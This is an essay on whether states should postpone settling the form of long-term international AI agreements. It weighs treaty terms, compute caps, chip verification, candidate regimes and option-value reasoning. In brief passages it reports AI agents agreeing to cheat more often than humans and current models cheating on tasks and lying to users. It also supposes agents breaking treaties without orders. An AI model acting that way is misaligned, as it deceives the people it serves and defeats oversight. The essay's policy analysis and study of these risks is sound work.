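# Deferring the Choice of Long-Term International AI Agreements: Adaptive Governance and Early Treaty Terms Compared

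## What an international AI agreement settles and what can be postponed

An international agreement on advanced AI is a treaty, or a looser arrangement between governments, that limits or steers how states and companies build and use the most capable AI systems. Researchers and campaigners have drafted such agreements since 2023, and governments have recently begun to call for them. Most drafts cover frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose models. Many also cover more advanced future systems: artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do essentially all the economically useful work that people can do, and superintelligence, which would be substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task.

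As of December 2026, no binding international agreement limits frontier AI. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights does not cap training or capability, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that many other initiatives rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that more than 20 countries and the European Union signed a declaration in September 2026 calling for binding oversight of frontier models. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the American and Chinese presidents agreed in November to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, but they have not yet set any rules.

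Negotiators of any treaty must decide how much to settle at signature. This is harder than usual for AI, partly because the technology changes so fast. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a historical trend: the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. If that trend held, a fixed limit on computation would, after three years, allow models as capable as ones that would have needed 27 times as much computation at signature.

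The risks are also disputed. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Governments that disagree about the danger will want different treaties.

Very few states lead in frontier AI. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models about seven months ahead of those from China, which is second. The two governments could settle a great deal between them, but either could block an agreement, and a seven-month lead is short enough that neither can be sure which terms will suit it in a few years. *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, a report from the AI policy research centre GovAI, addresses this problem. It treats the prospect of radical change as the reason to make agreements in advance, but also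 as what makes them hard to write, because nobody knows what the change will bring.

### The parts of a treaty

An AI treaty involves at least nine decisions, though people tend to argue about it as though it were one. The parties choose an aim, which is the outcome they want, and decide who the members will be. They choose a form, which is the basic design of the regime, such as a ban on spread, verified limits, a shared monopoly or a joint project. They set the obligations (what each party must do or refrain from doing), the numerical thresholds at which those obligations begin, and the verification methods the parties will use to check on each other. They also agree on decision rules, which determine who can interpret or change any of these terms, on how long the agreement runs, and on how a party may leave it.

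A cap on training computation is a good example because most drafts use one. Training is the stage at which a model learns from data, and engineers measure its scale in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a rule applies to an AI system. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ FLOP, above which a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk. Computation is only a stand-in for danger. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, while operations are fairly easy to define and count.

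A draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of superintelligence, is among the most detailed so far. Nearly every part of it has some firm terms and some that are left open.

| Part | Already fixed | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | No party builds superintelligence or permits work that materially advances toward it | Where the point of no return lies |
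| Members | The United States and China form the first Executive Council; other states may join the agreement | Which other states get a Council seat |
| Form | Verified limits on training, chips and research | Whether a monitored global AI project comes later |
| Obligations | No training above the cap; larger chip clusters move to declared sites within 120 days | The exact boundary of forbidden research |
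| Thresholds | A ban above 10²⁴ FLOP; prior approval above 10²² | Every figure is a best guess, and a technical body can change the thresholds |
| Verification | Chip tracking, inspections, monitoring of approved training | Technical details, in annexes that negotiators would still have to write |
| Decision rules | Consensus of the Council, so each member has a veto | Which powers the Council delegates |
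| Duration | Unlimited, with a review conference every three years | What would justify lifting the limits |
| Exit | Twelve months' notice, after extraordinary events | Which events qualify: the departing state judges |

Proposals that favour a compute threshold disagree on where to set it. Those collected by Scholefield and colleagues range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. The draft with the lowest threshold would have the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the number. It therefore settles the type of limit but leaves the number provisional.

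States can also do the reverse and set a numerical limit with very little institutional structure to support it. The American–Soviet treaties on nuclear missiles set hard limits and left implementation and verification to the two parties. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), each country worked out the details of inspection separately with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

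Negotiators can therefore write each part separately, but the parts may not work separately. A cap without verification is a valid legal term, but Scher and colleagues expect each of the two powers to assume that the other is hiding chips. The training cap and the chip limit also depend on each other. The draft lets anyone keep up to 16 Nvidia H100s (a widely used AI chip), or the equivalent in other chips, without monitoring. A set of 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025. A training run of 10²² FLOP on such a cluster takes around a week, so reaching the 10²⁴ cap would take about two years, too slow to be worth trying. If negotiators lowered the cap to 10²³ without changing the chip rule, a hidden cluster of this size could reach it in about ten weeks.

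### Deferring the limit, its end, or the institution

Suppose two governments agree that some cap is desirable but cannot agree on the rest. They could postpone the cap itself, the condition for lifting it, or the permanent body that will run it. All three are called "leaving things for later", but they lead to very different outcomes.

If states postpone a cap on AI training, they sign an agreement on aims and meetings and negotiate the limit afterwards. A framework convention provides a structure for this. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas (2024) describe a two-step process in which the parties first accept loosely specified obligations, then make them specific through protocols, which are further treaties under the convention. In September 2026, Singapore's foreign minister asked the United Nations to explore a framework convention for AI. Until a protocol on training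 enters into force, companies can train whatever they like under the convention, so a state that profits from training loses nothing if the negotiations are slow.

Postponing the condition for lifting the cap reverses those incentives. The limit applies from the first day, and the parties decide later what evidence would justify raising it. Finke calls such evidence a relaxation condition, and recommends that a new organisation, set up at the start, specify the conditions after a fixed period. Training stays under the cap while the talks continue, so delay favours whoever wants the limit to last. The drawbacks are a growing temptation to quit the agreement and lost benefits if AI turns out to be safe sooner than expected.

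The cap can operate before the permanent institution exists, under a stopgap such as joint inspection by the two governments, but who will control the cap remains undecided. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) lists several such questions for any new AI body, including whether it should be tightly centralised, whether it should vote by consensus or majority, and how it should update its own mandate. States outside the temporary arrangement have strong reason to hurry these talks, but the states inside it have much less, so a provisional two-member council could easily become permanent.

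### Deferral, vagueness and declarations

Deferral in the strict sense is a deliberate decision to settle a term later, with a date, an event or a procedure for settling it. For example, an agreement could defer a training cap by requiring the parties to adopt one within 18 months and, until then, not to exceed the largest training run completed before signature. If governments sign nothing, whether or not they hold talks, that is inaction, even if they call it deferral. If they sign a promise to apply "appropriate limits", the wording is vague, because each party can interpret it as it pleases and none is obliged to decide anything further.

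A vague treaty and a framework convention can look much alike on paper. *What exactly would an international AI treaty say*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the pandemic treaty as a warning. Members of the World Health Organization agreed in 2021 that they urgently needed a binding instrument, but in the author's view they never agreed on its purpose and settled for generic commitments that left each country in full control of its own health system. That is a harsh reading. The author's wider point is that states can sign with many details open if they share a clear goal, as the nuclear powers did in a series of treaties over several decades. A shared goal probably isn't enough, though. Someone must also be responsible for filling the gaps, because a framework convention whose protocols are never adopted constrains its members about as little as a vague treaty does.

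Declarations have a different weakness. Even clear wording may create no legal duty. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the two presidents accepted that principle in November. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how the principle will work. Such an understanding may well influence what armies do, but a later government can drop it without breaking a treaty.

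### Binding, revisable and locked-in terms

Much of the worry about early commitments comes from conflating binding treaty terms with locked-in ones. A binding term creates a legal duty for as long as it applies, while a locked-in term has become very hard or impossible to change. Many binding terms are also revisable, meaning that the treaty contains a workable procedure for changing them.

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement makes some terms much easier to change than others. The training cap would bind every party, but the head of the technical body could change it immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The new cap would last 30 days, after which it would need the Executive Council's approval. Changing the agreement's purpose requires a formal amendment and consensus on the Council, so either the United States or China could block it. The other parties may recommend amendments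 but cannot vote on them.

Adaptive governance means rules designed in advance to be monitored, reviewed and changed as evidence comes in. In a treaty, that requires someone to collect the evidence and a procedure for turning findings into new rules.

Leaving a term out of a treaty does not always keep the question open. The clearest case is exit, where negotiators who omit a clause because they cannot agree on one end up with a strict default rule. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, a party to a treaty with no exit clause may not withdraw unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it. All the parties together can end a treaty at any time by consent. One party alone can plead a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the change was unforeseen, the circumstances were an essential basis of its consent,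 and the change radically transforms the obligations it still has to perform. Finke thinks one plausible case would be a state outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance to overtake the members.

The law is only one source of lock-in. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a state may leave on a year's notice, but during that year it must hand over its large chip clusters or permanently disable them. A country that left would therefore lose most of its AI industry. Some changes can also become irreversible without a treaty. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and had openly released the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of many of them. The drafters accept that no agreement could now stop people from using those models, and they try only to prevent large modifications.

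### The two positions

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes as widely held the view that the world should put off consequential or long-lasting agreements until after a possible intelligence explosion, a period of very fast progress driven by AI doing AI research. On this view, people would by then know much more about the world they were regulating and would have had time to reflect on their own values. States can postpone such agreements and still do a good deal now. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), points to civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance, where states began with narrow, practical steps to reduce risk and built broader arrangements on them.

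Those who would fix some terms early believe that the chance to do so will pass. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) wants governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. Scher and colleagues hold that limits must be in place before a dangerous model appears, because nobody can reliably predict when that will happen, and that AI chips become harder to track as they spread. Forethought's argument concerns sharing future resources rather than bans. It holds that the United States and China might agree to share them while neither knows which will come out ahead, but that once one is clearly winning, it has little reason to sign.

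## Whether the best form of agreement can be known now

There is little reason to postpone choosing a treaty's permanent form if it is already clear which form would work. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, compare the options and conclude that it is too soon to tell. They focus mainly on military AI. They think professional norms and national standards can manage much of civilian AI but would fail for a technology that could shift the balance of power, because states would exempt their own armed forces or cut corners to get ahead. In their view, only four regimes could govern AI in states' military sectors.

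### Four candidate regimes

Non-proliferation with norms of use, or NPT+ (after the nuclear treaty), confines the most dangerous AI to a small club of states. Members agree on how they will use AI and compensate other countries, for example by letting them use models online without handing the models over. NPT+ requires a way to track inputs, mainly chips, and great powers that make non-proliferation central to their foreign policy, as the United States did with nuclear weapons. Leading states accept NPT+ more readily than other regimes because it protects their position. Cheating also does less damage, just as the tenth country to get a nuclear weapon changes the balance of power far less than the first. But NPT+ does not stop members from racing each other, and commercial pressure can weaken it. After the Cold War, the weaker Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom, a strict system of export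 controls.

Verifiable limits also bind the great powers. Governments might enforce caps on AI development at home while other states check their compliance, or an international body might have to approve every large training run. Either version works only if inspectors can detect cheating early enough for other states to stop it before it changes the balance of power. Each great power must tolerate intrusive monitoring, and none will want to sign if the regime's collapse would leave it far behind. Simple rules help because a ban on all very large computations is easier to check than a rule that allows some of them.

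An international monopoly would give one body sole control of the most advanced AI. The model is the American Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946, which concluded that inspection alone offered no prospect of security from nuclear weapons and proposed international control of uranium and thorium, including the mines. The equivalent for AI would be control of the supply of advanced chips. Inspectors would have to check that nobody else had enough chips, but not judge what each training run was for. The monopoly would need to control some essential input or have a lead so large that nobody tried to catch up. It would also need protection against capture by one state. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest requiring digital keys from several powers to start a training run, or putting data centres where any major power could destroy them.

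De facto hegemony requires no agreement. One actor gets so far ahead that others cannot catch up, perhaps through economies of scale or by using a temporary military advantage to make its position permanent. The authors think this raises the most serious ethical concerns of the four, but they do not consider it unlikely.

### Three unanswered questions

The choice between these regimes depends largely on three things that nobody knew in 2024. One is whether countries can enjoy the benefits of AI without receiving the dangerous technology or its main inputs. If they can, an NPT+ club can compensate outsiders. If the chips that run an ordinary economy are also enough for dangerous AI, outsiders will resist restrictions on those chips. That would leave universal limits or a monopoly that shares what it produces.

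It was also unclear whether AI would lead to weapons of large-scale destruction that nobody could defend against. If small groups could use such weapons, any regime would have to keep the technology in few hands. If defenders could keep up, the case for a closed club would be weaker.

Finally, the incentive to take dangerous risks may or may not level off as AI improves. It did with nuclear weapons, because once the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after any attack, an extra warhead added little, and they could agree to limit their numbers. The same might happen with AI if developers learned to build a class of reliably safe systems and had little to gain by going beyond it. NPT+ could then be enough. If a more powerful system is always worth some extra risk, club members will keep taking dangerous risks, and the world will need verified limits or a monopoly. Hegemony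 could also end the race if the followers gave up, in which case caps would do harm by keeping the rivals close together.

### The missing precedent

Emery-Xu and colleagues also make a historical claim that counts against verified limits. They find no clear example of major powers accepting such limits on developing a powerful military technology for which they had no substitute. They discuss three apparent counterexamples.

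The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The major powers already had a better substitute in nuclear weapons, and British analysts thought biological weapons had a "negligible additional deterrent effect next to the megaton bomb". The convention has no verification provisions, and the Soviet Union flagrantly violated it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids placing nuclear weapons in space, which neither superpower much wanted to do by then. It restricts deployment, which is easier to observe and reverse than development. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences that did not work well at the time, and the United States withdrew once such defences began to look viable.

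All three cases fit the claim, but its wording makes it hard to refute, because almost any weapon that states have given up can be described afterwards as weak or replaceable. The paper's appendix of arms control treaties since 1868 contains harder cases that the paper barely discusses. It lists inspections under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and an "intrusive verification regime" under the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. For START I, the 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, it lists only national technical means, which are each side's own satellites and sensors. START I also provided for on-site inspections, and MIRI's *Summary* of its draft AI treaty cites them as a model for inspecting data centres.

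Great powers have therefore accepted intrusive inspection of their most powerful weapons, but they have not clearly given up a capability that was still gaining them an advantage. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the START treaties to the falling value of each extra warhead, so the precedent helps AI negotiators only if the value of further AI progress falls too. Arms control also usually relies on the threat of retaliation against violators, but a single violation involving very advanced AI might leave nobody able to retaliate.

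### Steps that pay off under every regime

The authors consider NPT+ the most feasible regime that states could negotiate, but they cannot say whether it would be enough. Under the Collingridge dilemma, early rules may miss the real risks, and late rules face a technology that has already spread. The authors place AI in the early stage. Even a regime that suits present conditions may not last. NPT+ preserves the current balance of power, which could shift, and verified limits become easier to evade as training needs less computation.

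Some steps would be useful whichever regime turns out best. Governments could study how existing institutions might serve each one, and how broad regimes grow out of small groups. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, began in the G7 and now has 40 members. Governments could also develop ways to track advanced chips and require sellers to know their customers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) applies the same reasoning to American export controls. Officials could ask a buyer at short notice to return randomly chosen chips, or audit how much computing power cloud companies supply to each customer. These checks would strengthen export enforcement now and test methods that a later treaty might need.

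### Sharing the benefits without the technology

Online access is the obvious way to share AI's benefits while keeping control of the technology. The developer keeps the model's weights, can block dangerous requests and can cut off a customer. A developer gives up that control by releasing an open-weight model, which anyone can download. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* describes it as probably the best open-weight model at the time.

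Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has since matched Claude Mythos 5, an American model from June, on three simulated computer networks that the British government uses to test hacking ability (AI Security Institute, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). In July the institute estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025, and it thinks the gap has broadly held. Once a model has been downloaded, users can remove its safeguards and the developer cannot recall it.

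A club that withheld a new capability would therefore have only months before outsiders could download something similar, unless China joined and stopped its companies from publishing their best models. That restriction would put China at a disadvantage. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) suggests that the American strategy of betting on frontier models may be losing ground to cheaper, open alternatives.

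Even customers who only have online access to a model can copy part of its capability by training another model on its outputs, a technique known as distillation. But Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese developers face a crackdown on distillation as well as export controls on chips, and could fall up to nine months behind. Sharing AI's benefits separately from the technology therefore looks technically possible, but governments would have to police both open releases and distillation.

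### Attack and defence

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger with a small drug company that used AI to search for toxic molecules and found 40,000 candidates within hours. Many were predicted to be far more toxic than the nerve agent VX. Someone would still have to make and deliver such a molecule to use it as a weapon.

Cybersecurity provides more recent evidence, though mostly about attackers. In July 2026 the British institute and its American counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a benchmark of how well models turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, gives Kimi K3 an overall score of 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. K3.1 Pro's results a few months later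 come from different tests, so the scores are not directly comparable, but they suggest that attack skills spread quickly. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that each successful attack by K3.1 Pro cost only about $42 to run, and that the model refused none of the tasks.

This does not show that AI favours attack overall, because defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first, and neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed the hardest network. Scher and colleagues think it may eventually be possible to secure all critical computer systems, but they expect a period in which AI can attack systems that are not yet secured. They suggest that defence might never catch up with biological weapons. A temporary advantage for attackers would justify holding back new models for some months while defenders prepare,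 but a permanent club would need stronger evidence, probably from biology.

### Whether the race levels off

The United States and China are close competitors, though estimates of the gap vary. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put the performance gap at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state-owned China Daily, put it at about 3%. Such averages can hide large differences on hard tasks, as Kimi K3's hacking scores show. Ahmed's report also suggests that the gap could widen again.

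Neither country has taken a clear lead, so there is little sign yet of hegemony through economies of scale. Emery-Xu and colleagues think verified limits are easiest to agree on before one side has a large lead to give up, but close rivals also have the most reason to keep racing. Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) describes both countries as racing even as they express concern about the risks.

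AI that does AI research could make a small lead much larger. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects AI systems to do a substantial share of that research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement enters into force. It is not publicly established how much a shortage of computing power would slow this process. If computing power is the main constraint, the country with the most chips could pull ahead, which makes hegemony more likely. If good ideas matter more, a rival with fewer chips might catch up suddenly, so neither side could feel secure. Neither case resembles the nuclear stalemate that made extra warheads nearly worthless. The evidence so far suggests that the incentive to take risks is not levelling off, which counts against relying on NPT+ alone.

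### Progress in verification

Researchers have solved some parts of verifying limits better than others. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU*. They expect inspectors to be able to control declared data centres, since inspectors can cut the power as a last resort. New chips are also fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. Only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, and TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips.

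Finding chips that already exist is much harder. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre with about 10,000 H100 chips, which draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment. One with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit inside a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that even with ownership records, around a million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips would remain unaccounted for. The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but the figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide the building.

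How much this matters depends on the cap. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would pass a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in roughly a day but would need about three years to reach 10²⁷. Four proposals in the comparison set a cap, and these range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. Satellites might be enough to enforce the loosest caps, but enforcing the tightest would require finding much smaller sites. However, loose caps leave less margin for improvement in algorithms.

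A treaty could try to slow that improvement by restricting research, but this is harder to verify than a limit on training. Scher cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. The MIRI draft would let anyone keep 16 without monitoring. However, some ideas need larger, more visible experiments to confirm that they work at scale, and probably only tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier. Scher lists 28 ways to check on these researchers, including rewards for whistleblowers and automated code reviews, but some are not ready to use. If AI systems take over the research, they will be harder to find than human researchers, although monitoring them closely raises fewer legal and moral objections.

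Engineers are also working on evidence that both rivals could accept. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records the data entering and leaving a cluster, so that neither side has to trust the other's chips. The device is only a schematic design so far.

### AI agents that follow treaties

New technology could also change which forms of agreement are feasible. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that states deploy AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that follow instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. The treaty would bind the state in law and constrain its software directly.

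Treaty-following AI agents might reduce the need for inspectors to monitor everything a government does with its agents. Such monitoring could expose military secrets. These agents could also make promises to share benefits more credible. A country that is behind in AI has reason to fear that the leader will drop such promises once its lead is large enough, and the article suggests that treaty-following agents could make them nearly irrevocable. That would help NPT+, which depends on compensating outsiders.

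Without such a constraint, AI agents could make treaties less reliable. An agent might break a treaty to benefit its government without being ordered to, and other states could not tell whether the government had intended the breach. The article cites experiments in which people were more dishonest when they delegated tasks to AI agents, and in which the agents agreed to cheat more often than human helpers did.

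The proposal has large gaps as a basis for choosing a regime now. It covers only agents that states deploy, not private ones, and it would not reveal a secret training run. Attackers might hijack the agents, and rivals would have to verify that the agents in use were built to follow treaties. Technical solutions like this face a general difficulty, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, because a rival must be able to examine the system to trust it, but that openness also helps anyone who wants to interfere with it. Treaty-following agents therefore look more useful for rules about how states use AI than for caps on training. Nearly irrevocable promises would also be dangerous if the parties had chosen the wrong form of agreement.

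### The case that enough is already known

Scher and colleagues do not think states need to answer all these questions before choosing verified limits. Their main premise is that AI developers are not on track to align superintelligence (make it reliably pursue what people want), and that an unaligned one could kill everyone no matter who built it. If so, confining development to a few states would not be enough. An international project would not help either, because its staff would know no more than a company's about how to align the system. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept this logic, so the disagreement is mostly about the premise. They write that limiting development might be the only suitable approach if reducing the number of developers could not prevent a dangerously misaligned AI.

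The evidence on hacking and the US–China gap has almost no bearing on that premise. Scher and colleagues instead cite current models that cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts to stop them. This shows that current training methods are unreliable, but it is weaker evidence about how a much more capable system would behave.

Scher and colleagues' practical premises are easier to test. They hold that verification is feasible because AI chips are expensive, specialised and made through a concentrated supply chain. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis supports this for new chips, but much less for small hidden clusters, which matter greatly under a cap as low as 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues also hold that delay makes limits harder to enforce, and recent evidence mostly supports this. Capable open-weight models are spreading, and progress in algorithms can come in jumps.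 They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. This is a good argument for acting soon, but it does not show that verified limits would still work after another such jump.

The drafters also assume that the United States and China could get most other countries to join, which is plausible given their lead. It is more doubtful that the two would accept limits themselves, and Scher and colleagues agree that the political will does not yet exist. MIRI suggests that the two governments begin by tracking chips at home, then give each other notice of major training runs and test verification methods together before they accept binding limits. Much of this overlaps with what Emery-Xu and colleagues recommend under any regime, so governments could start on it before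 deciding which form of agreement is best.

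## The value and the cost of waiting

Governments will have to choose a form of agreement, either now or when they know more. Scholars of technology have explained why a technology is hard to control both early and late in its development, and economists have worked out how much keeping a choice open is worth.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they know too little about the harm it will do to justify controls. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). The early ignorance is hard to avoid because a technology's effects become evident only once people deploy it widely, as *Social Control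 of Technological Risks* explains.

Croy (1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Today people know about the harm, but changing cars also means changing the many other things that depend on them.

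Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would help. He recommended decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo the damage at little expense. Croy objects that such flexibility costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to buy without some forecast of the mistakes. In 1908, for example, no one could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution. But Croy also thinks that the effects of most technologies are partly predictable. The effects of the electric car in 1990 were much easier to predict than those of the car in 1908. The effects of AI also seem partly predictable. Governments already know that hacking skills reach open-weight models within months, but they do not know whether the race for better AI will level off.

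*Crafting International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Maas, 2024) applies the dilemma to treaties. Late control is hard partly because by then each state knows what it stands to gain or lose and defends its position. But lawyers can also start too soon, as when they debated a "Center of the Earth Treaty" in the 1950s and a global regime for weather control in the 1960s and 1970s. Maas contrasts these with the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear technology, whose failure delayed effective governance of nuclear weapons by decades. Weather control never became practical, so premature law on it could not have done much damage, but a premature AI treaty could do more because AI is already in use.

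### Option value

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studies a similar choice about land, and *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the model. In the model, a landowner can preserve or develop a piece of land in each of two periods. Development is irreversible, so developing in the first period settles the choice for both. The owner does not yet know how much the land will be worth in the second period, developed or preserved, but will find out before that period starts.

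A conventional analyst would work out the average future benefit of each choice and pick the higher one. Fisher admits to having done this too. The mistake is that an owner who preserves the land now does not have to settle for the average. They can wait for the facts and then choose whichever use turns out better. Let θ stand for the unknown facts, B(0, θ) for the second-period benefit of preserved land, and B(1, θ) for that of developed land. Then:

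Option value = E[max{B(0, θ), B(1, θ)}] − max{E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)]}

E means the expected value, the average over all possibilities weighted by their likelihood. The first term is the average result if the owner learns the facts before choosing the better use. The second is the higher of the two uses' average results, if the owner must choose without the facts. The first term can never be smaller, because an owner who knows the facts can still make the choice they would have made without them. It is larger only if some possible discovery would change the decision.

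Waiting has option value only if decision-makers learn something by waiting and are still free to act on it, and Fisher points out that neither is worth anything without the other. This is true even if they are not averse to risk. Option value increases the benefits needed to justify irreversible action, but as the OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains, development now can still be right if its benefits are large enough. The effect may also be modest. The OECD cites a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value justified preserving more forest, but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how much the forests benefit other countries.

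For treaties, the equivalent of developing the land is to lock in a form of agreement that nobody can change later.

### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose two possible worlds are equally likely. In one, the race for better AI levels off, and a non-proliferation club works best. In the other, the race continues, and verified limits work best. A treaty whose form matches the world is worth 100, a mismatched treaty 20, and no treaty 0.

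If governments lock in one of the forms now, they have an even chance of being right:

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60

If they wait, they get a signal that identifies the right form 80% of the time:

0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84

The option value is therefore 84 − 60 = 24. With a perfect signal, waiting would be worth 100 and the option value would be 40.

This assumes that the governments can still agree later. Let p be the probability that they can't, in which case they get 0. Waiting is then worth 84 × (1 − p), which equals 60 when p is about 0.29. So if the chance of no later agreement is more than about 29%, locking in a form with only an even chance of being right is better than waiting.

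Governments could also sign now and revise later. They pick either form and switch if the signal favours the other one, at a cost of 10. Half the time the signal supports the form they signed, and they keep it, which is worth 84. The other half of the time it favours the other form. If they can switch, they get 84 − 10 = 74. If one party blocks the change, they are stuck with a form that has only a 20% chance of being right:

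0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 20 = 36

If nobody ever blocks revision, signing now is worth 0.5 × 84 + 0.5 × 74 = 79. If someone always does, it is worth 0.5 × 84 + 0.5 × 36 = 60, the same as lock-in, because a treaty that nobody can revise is locked in whatever its text says. If revision is blocked half the time, signing now is worth the average of 79 and 60, or 69.5. Waiting is worth 84 × (1 − p), so signing now is better when p is more than about 17%.

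| Choice now | Value | Beats waiting if the chance of no later agreement exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Lock in one form | 60 | 29% |
| Sign; revision always fails | 60 | 29% |
| Sign; revision fails half the time | 69.5 | 17% |
| Sign; revision never fails | 79 | 6% |

The chance of no later agreement and the chance of a blocked revision probably rise together, since a state that would refuse to sign a treaty in five years might also refuse to revise one. If both chances equal p, signing now is worth 79 − 19p and waiting is worth 84 − 84p, so signing now is better once p exceeds about 8%. Waiting loses more value as p rises because a failed negotiation leaves the parties with no treaty, whereas after a failed revision they still have the original, which might be the right one.

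The value of waiting also depends heavily on the quality of the evidence. If the signal were right only 60% of the time, waiting would be worth at most 68, and lock-in would be the better choice once p exceeded about 12%.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) describes a similar three-way choice for companies adopting AI. A company can deploy a system now, wait, or pay for a limited pilot without committing fully. The pilot produces information the company would not get by waiting. The treaty example leaves out this advantage, but a first treaty could have it too. Inspectors who had spent two years checking data centres would know much more about whether verified limits work than negotiators who had spent those years talking.

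### The argument for deferral, premise by premise

Those who would postpone the choice of a permanent form need all four of these premises:

1. Information will arrive.
2. It will bear on the choice of form.
3. The parties will still be able and willing to act on it.
4. Little irreversible harm will happen in the meantime.

There is plenty of support for the claim that more evidence will come. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes growing evidence of AI in real cyberattacks and new rules in several jurisdictions on transparency and incident reporting. The main objection is that the evidence may not come just because time passes. Arrow and Fisher assumed that evidence would come whatever the owner did with the land. *Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann, 1985) calls this "independent learning". With AI, people may learn about some dangers only by building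 and deploying the systems that cause them.

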